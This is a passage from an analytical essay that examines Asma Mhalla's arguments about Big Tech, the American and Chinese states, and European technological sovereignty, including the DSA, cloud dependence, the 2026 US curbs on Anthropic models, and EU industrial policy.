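Mhalla described the American and Chinese models as "very similar" only in their use of technology to pursue power. She separated techno-authoritarian states such as China from countries with safeguards such as France, but did not say which group the United States belongs to, although her comparison of it with China depends on that.

Both governments can punish a company quickly. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within days the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant, the payments company he controlled, and the following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Trump's order against Anthropic was at least as abrupt.

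American companies have more ways to resist their government than Chinese companies do. Alibaba publicly accepted its fine and promised to comply. Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon's terms and, like any American company, could challenge the government in court, where Meta had just won. Both governments can compel companies to hand over data, but Chinese companies have no independent court to turn to.

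American technology companies can also influence the state more easily than Chinese ones can. New Left Review argues that technology entrepreneurs used the start of Trump's second term to shield their most profitable businesses from public scrutiny and gain influence over the federal bureaucracy. Beijing's treatment of Ma suggests how it might respond to a businessman who tried that. So the two states may want similar things from technology, as Mhalla says, but they differ in how they can get them and how companies can refuse.

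She seems to have moved away from the comparison herself. In *Cyberpunk*, as Sautter and Cadou summarise it, China monitors what citizens do, while the newer American method conditions citizens' minds until they submit willingly. The reviewers call this "voluntary servitude", a phrase from the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie. Mhalla had earlier told the Paris councillors that talking about technology in those terms was rather idiotic.

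### *Cyberpunk* and the claim of a new regime

Mhalla's second book, *Cyberpunk, le nouveau système totalitaire* (2025), goes beyond cooperation and dependence and claims that technology companies and the American state are forming a new kind of regime. The summary by its publisher, Seuil, presents Trump and Musk as a two-headed creature, with one head in charge and the other coding the system, and describes a hybrid regime in which the state withdraws to control everything better. Seven Stories Press, which publishes the English edition, instead calls Big Tech a "parallel sovereignty", which suggests two powers side by side. Mhalla's own word, quoted by the Leipziger Zeitung (2026), is "Dileviathan", a "dystopian fusion" of the mega-corporations with a state that has been taken apart and rebuilt.

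The fusion Mhalla describes is hard to reconcile with the quarrels of 2025 and 2026. Trump and Musk had already fallen out when her book appeared in September 2025. She does allow for conflict, since Sautter and Cadou report her warning that it would be unwise to wait for Big Tech and the Big State to tear each other apart. But if both cooperation and open conflict are signs of the same regime, it is difficult to say what would count against her thesis. La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), a discussion with Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, describes a looser alliance between the technology industry and the American right, held together more by shared enemies than by shared principles. Such an alliance would probably split when interests diverge, as they did over Claude.

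Pirić also finds the book's story suggestive but not always verified, and says that a book about a future order is bound to rely on speculation. Mhalla merges movements that Pirić would keep apart: Trump's MAGA movement, neofascism, accelerationism (the belief that speeding capitalism up will break the existing order) and neoreaction, which wants small, privately owned states in place of democracy. Pirić thinks neoreaction influenced some wealthy people, including Peter Thiel, but is now largely a label used by fringe groups online. If so, it is weak evidence of what a whole government intends. She also thinks Mhalla presents American developments as universal, although Europe's institutions and history differ enough to need their own analysis. The Leipziger Zeitung's reviewer is far more favourable, but mostly agrees with the thesis without testing it.

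Mhalla's best argument in *Cyberpunk* survives most of these objections. According to Pirić, she points to a contradiction in Trump's second term, in which the government claims enormous power for the nation while weakening the state through privatisation and deregulation. Seuil's line about a state that withdraws in order to control suggests how it could do both. Surveillance used to need many officials, but a government that can buy it as software could dismiss many of them and still watch more people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much the same danger in a January 2026 essay quoted by Fortune, writing that a powerful AI reading billions of conversations could find "pockets of disloyalty" and help to stamp them out. A month later his company lost its place at the Pentagon, partly because it would not drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's demand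 that Anthropic allow every lawful use does not prove that it planned such surveillance, but it would have removed the supplier's own restrictions and left the limit to American law.

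## State sovereignty and Europe's position between the United States and China

In the dispute over Claude, a company and a government argued about who should limit the military's use of a model, and American voters had little say. Mhalla starts from the voters, defining sovereignty as a people's capacity to determine itself under agreed rules. She told Souveraine Tech that she preferred this definition to "supreme power", a phrase that could excuse total control. Elected officials hold power only on loan from the people, and she thought French officials often forgot this.

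By this definition, a country can lose sovereignty without foreign involvement. Mhalla complained that French politicians wanted to try out surveillance technology everywhere without an honest public debate. The European Parliament instead ties sovereignty to reducing strategic dependencies and protecting critical infrastructure, in a resolution its members adopted by 471 votes to 68 in January 2026 (Parlement européen, *La souveraineté technologique européenne et les infrastructures numériques*, 2026). A city that installed French facial recognition cameras without consulting its residents would fit the Parliament's idea of sovereignty but not Mhalla's.

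### Companies with the powers of states

Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, is a good example of a company using a state's powers, though Mhalla gave no detailed example at the Ville de Paris hearing. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, writes in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (2026), an article for the French journal *Politique étrangère*, that Ukraine's army relies on Starlink to communicate. She adds that Musk reportedly prevented a drone attack on the Russian fleet by refusing to provide the service for it, because he feared escalation. A government would normally make that decision and answer to its parliament for it.

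The common-carrier status that interests Mhalla would require a social network to carry every lawful post, as a railway must take any passenger who pays. Texas wrote the idea into a 2021 law. In July 2024, five weeks after Mhalla spoke, the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, so American legislators have little room to impose the status on social networks. In Europe, the status would conflict with rules meant to make large platforms reduce the harm they do, sometimes by showing lawful posts to fewer people. It would suit cloud and satellite services better, because their customers mostly need to know that the supplier will keep serving them.

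In *Between retreat and return*, an essay for the European University Institute, Bosoer doubts that such companies are displacing the state. She revisits *The Retreat of the State*, the 1996 book in which Susan Strange argued that authority was passing from governments to markets. Bosoer accepts that the companies have gained enormous power. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the EU opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022. But this power has made governments notice how vulnerable they are and demand more control. Washington is one of the few exceptions, probably because most of the companies are American.

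Mhalla is closer to this view than her language suggests. She called France dependent but still sovereign, and said that no law prevented it from stopping a foreign service, as Russia had done with Twitter. This overstates the state's freedom, because in a democracy the courts also decide when the state may block a platform. The French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024, and the following April the country's highest administrative court ruled the ban unlawful.

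### What Europe lacks

In a 2022 discussion with Gaudot, Mhalla said Europe had valuable parts of the technology industry but controlled no complete chain. ASML makes indispensable machines, but it needs partners on three continents, and production stops if one of them refuses to cooperate. STMicroelectronics, the Franco-Italian chipmaker, concentrates on older generations of chips. Pierre Buhler (2026), a former French diplomat, notes in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that no European or national law can restrict exports as far as American law can, so Europe cannot make full use even of ASML's near-monopoly. Szczepanski (2026) writes in *AI: Europe's True Strategic Assets Can Be Counted on One Hand* that few other European products give the continent bargaining power, and does not count the French AI company Mistral among them.

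Recent French figures support Mhalla's account of dependence. They appear in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026), the minutes of the meeting on 8 July 2026 at which a parliamentary inquiry adopted its report. American companies account for nearly 80% of purchases from the fifty largest suppliers of software to public bodies. The ministries that depend most on American suppliers also have the fewest digital skills of their own. Some have outsourced more than 60% of the work, and occasionally 90%, when even the project manager came from outside. Mhalla had said that a state short of technical staff would end up in this position.

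The consequences of relying on American models became obvious on 12 June 2026, when the White House sharply restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced ones. European companies that had begun to rely on them lost access overnight, Bradford writes in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026). According to Buhler, the US government cited national security and extended the ban to foreigners inside the United States. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry, told his colleagues that the "kill switch" was now a reality.

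In 2022 Mhalla feared that dependence would force Europe to follow American policy on China. The June ban covered all foreigners, so loyalty would not have spared the Europeans. Buhler explains this kind of power using the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of "weaponised interdependence". A state that controls the central points of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Mhalla's remarks on the cloud were mostly about surveillance, but since then Europeans have had more experience of being cut off. After Washington sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, he could no longer use American payment systems such as Visa.

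### Defensive normative sovereignty

Mhalla says that Europe uses rules to make up for the technology it lacks. She calls this "defensive normative sovereignty". Europe cannot replace the American companies, so it keeps some control over how they behave on its territory. Her examples are the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022.

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess how their services might spread illegal content or damage elections, and reduce the risk. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The DMA limits market power by barring "gatekeepers", companies that many businesses must go through to reach customers, from practices such as ranking their own services above a competitor's. Both laws cover services offered to customers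 in Europe, wherever the company has its headquarters. Mhalla says the DSA "territorialises" companies with American roots.

Mhalla doubted from the start that Europe could enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). In 2022 the regulators still lacked settled budgets, staff and skills. By 2024 she objected that enforcement was too slow. A false story can spread within minutes, she told the Paris councillors, while an investigation takes months at best. She thought the law worked better as a signal to foreign companies that Europe expected them to obey its rules. Her criticism is a little unfair, because the DSA also requires platforms to assess risks before anything goes wrong. But she was right about the delay. The Commission opened its case against Musk's platform X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later.

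The French inquiry found the same weakness across European digital law. Penalties against the largest American companies total almost €17 billion, including €12 billion against Google, but they often come too late and the authorities do not always collect them. Cyrielle Chatelain, who wrote the inquiry's report, also pointed to Ireland, which handles major privacy cases against companies that its economy depends on.

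Bradford considers regulation more powerful, and on her account "defensive" understates Europe's influence. She argues that companies can lobby against a law but must eventually obey it or leave the market. Sam Altman once suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU because of its regulations, then withdrew the threat within days. European rules can also spread abroad, which Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A developer that trained a separate model for Europe would pay for training twice, so it may apply the European standard everywhere.

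American hostility to Europe's digital regulations is some evidence for Bradford's view, since the United States would be unlikely to fight rules that had no effect. Thibout (2025), in *Trump, Brussels and the Digital Giants*, discusses Trump's demand that Europe repeal them. At the end of 2025 the United States banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner it blamed for the regulations, from entering the country. Bradford acknowledges that Europe has begun to loosen its AI rules in the hope of faster growth. She thinks governments are able to control technology companies but are sometimes unwilling to do so.

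Mhalla's word "defensive" describes the limit of even well-enforced rules. The EU can use them to keep a product out of Europe, but not to make Washington allow a product to be sold there. The Brussels effect depends on a company wanting to sell to Europeans, and in June 2026 the company's own government stopped it from doing so.

### Strategic autonomy and how to reach it

Mhalla therefore wants an industrial policy alongside the rules. Her goal is "strategic autonomy", which she defines as the ability to maintain a balance of power with allies and adversaries alike. Europe would still import much of its technology, but it would identify what it does well in each industry and make itself indispensable there, so that any country considering cutting it off would have something to lose. She thinks this can keep Europe from becoming the prize in the contest between China and the United States.

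Mhalla set out the practical steps in an interview with Souveraine Tech, probably in late 2021 or early 2022. She mentions metaverses, a fashionable subject after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and describes the DSA and DMA as still in preparation. She does not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Mhalla proposes that France begin by working with the American tech giants on projects of general interest, using them to acquire technology and skills much as China did over twenty or thirty years. France would keep strategic assets, core state functions and data governance under its own control. It would stop spreading money across start-ups in every fashionable field and redirect the €1.2 billion already allocated to them towards advanced research and a few niches, for which she suggests mobility, space, biotechnology and advanced robotics. Public purchasing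 would support the industry, and looser competition rules would allow larger groups to form. Abroad, France would demand reciprocity and be ready to end a collaboration, whatever the consequences.

The weakest step in Mhalla's argument is the transfer of skills. China could demand technology because foreign companies wanted access to its market and often needed a Chinese partner to enter it. A French public contract gives France much less bargaining power, and Mhalla does not explain why an American company would train its future competitor.

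Europe has also gained skills from people who took jobs with American companies and then came home. Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told the Paris hearing that Mistral's founders had learned to train large models this way. He thought only about fifty people in the world had that experience. One French engineer at OpenAI had as much computing power to himself as the whole of Jean Zay, France's public supercomputer. Paying researchers well and giving them computing power may therefore do more to bring skills to Europe than any contract clause.

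At the end of the hearing, Mhalla argued that a strict test of nationality misses Mistral's strengths, because the company has French talent trained in America and distributes its models through American clouds. She called technological autarky dead and said Europe needed a well-governed interdependence with the United States. Her advice had changed little since the earlier interview, but her tone towards advocates of self-sufficiency was sharper.

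Mhalla recommended interdependence eight months before Trump returned to office. In *Cyberpunk* she takes a much darker view of the American state and its technology companies. On that view they would be poor partners for interdependence, and it is unclear whether she would still recommend it.

### European policy in 2025 and 2026

The EU has moved towards the industrial policy that Mhalla wanted. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe an "AI continent", and on 3 June 2026 it proposed a technology sovereignty package. *L’Europe veut désormais construire la technologie qu’elle régule* (FW.MEDIA, 2026), from a French trade publication, takes the package to mean that Europe now wants to build the technology it regulates. The Commission proposed a second Chips Act at the same time. According to Buhler, the first was meant to double Europe's share of world chip production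 to 20% by 2030, but the share has stayed at around 10%. Member states and the European Parliament must still approve the new measures.

Governments have gone further with public purchasing. Buhler reports that the Commission awarded €180 million of data storage contracts in 2026 to four European companies and excluded American ones because of the CLOUD Act. France has adopted its own videoconferencing software for government use and taken the management of its national health data away from Microsoft. Mhalla had called Microsoft's management of the data a problem in the Souveraine Tech interview. She said that American companies had the better product, but that France would never build an industry if it always put off the effort.

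Mhalla may have underestimated the alternatives to non-European suppliers. The French inquiry estimated that public bodies spend €1.5 billion on these suppliers and could directly replace about €1 billion of this. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, nevertheless told the National Assembly in May 2026 that Europe was failing to use public procurement as an industrial weapon, as Szczepanski reported. Mensch stands to gain from such a policy, but the inquiry's figures support him.

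The inquiry also proposed ways to protect strategic companies. The state could hold a "golden share" in Mistral, which would let it block certain decisions, including changes of ownership. Companies that took public money and soon sold themselves to American buyers would have to repay it. Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative deputy, found repayment too punitive and preferred to help companies grow in France. Her objection matters for Mhalla's plan too, because a company that cannot raise enough money in Europe may have to sell even if it faces a penalty.

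The largest sums are for computing. The Commission's plan of April 2025 provided for up to five AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €20 billion. Euronews' *Sommet IA de Dublin* (2026) covers the November 2026 summit in Dublin where EU leaders discussed how to catch up with the United States and China. By then Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who also said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026).

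The gigafactories would give European developers more computing power at home but would probably leave them dependent on American processors, since Nvidia has about 90% of the market. Data centres in Europe also don't necessarily serve European companies. France's grid operator has reserved 15 gigawatts for data-centre projects, of which the inquiry traced only 1.4 gigawatts to European operators and 4.5 to American cloud companies and other foreign operators. Investors who had not said who would use their centres held another 9 gigawatts. Chatelain expected the American cloud companies to take much of that space because they could pay the most.

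### Open models as another route

Europe could also avoid choosing between the United States and China by using models that anyone can download. Bradford says China leads in producing them. Buhler adds that Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much as American ones and can run on the customer's own servers, whereas American models run only on servers under American control. He exaggerates the contrast, because Meta and OpenAI have also released downloadable models, but it holds for the most advanced American systems. A German manufacturer that ran a Chinese model on its own servers would be safe from a remote shutdown.

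This fits Mhalla's idea of strategic autonomy, since a customer with several suppliers is harder to threaten. But it solves only part of the problem, because the manufacturer still needs chips and relies on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions. Chinese developers also have to train their models to respect state censorship. In Paris, Mhalla raised a similar concern about American software, warning that programs for courts could bring the assumptions of American common law into the French legal system.

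French deputies had much the same argument about open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and modify. The inquiry called for a foundation to develop it and a reserved share of public contracts. Vincent Thiébaut, who had worked with such software, replied that it doesn't guarantee sovereignty, because users still depend on whoever maintains it. Nicolas Bonnet agreed but thought open-source software reduced dependence, since someone else can repair the code if the original supplier stops maintaining it. Bonnet's more modest claim is also the better argument for open AI models.

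### Scale and speed

Buhler's objection is harder for Mhalla to answer. He argues that American and Chinese companies win because they invest on a vast scale and move fast, and Europe does neither. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were due to spend about $720 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The money for all seven gigafactories is about a twentieth of that. In June the French government announced €655 million for AI. *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (Fayon, Mawet and Lambert, 2026) compares that sum with the hundreds of billions spent in America.

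More public money alone would not close the gap. Governments in the EU and the United States both spend about 0.7% of GDP on research and development, but American businesses spend nearly twice as much as European ones. European business spending also goes largely to established industries, above all cars. Buhler cites economists, including the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, who call this a "middle technology trap", in which companies keep improving mature products while growth moves elsewhere.

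Some of the niches Mhalla proposes for Europe look doubtful in this light. Mobility is close to the car industry, where Europe already concentrates its research. In space, Europe has about a tenth as many satellites as the United States, and Buhler says it also lags in biotechnology. Robotics looks better, since Bradford counts it among Europe's strengths. Bradford agrees with Mhalla that Europe should be selective about where it competes. Bradford doubts that Europe can compete in large language models and would have it concentrate on using AI in industries where the United States and China have no built-in advantage.

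Mhalla recognised part of the scale problem when she called the single European market "theoretical" and complained that competition law prevented large groups from forming. Buhler likewise blames Europe's 27 legal systems. EESC's *Delivering Europe's Technological Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the head of an employers' group asked the Commission in March 2026 for conditions that would let companies grow across borders. A niche company needs those reforms as much as a giant does, because it has to sell a specialised product to a large market.

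ASML is the best evidence that a niche can still give Europe power. The company took about two decades to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography from a research project into a machine for mass production, which fits Mhalla's horizon of twenty to thirty years. AI changes much faster, so a government that follows her advice has to choose niches that will still matter when the investment produces results.
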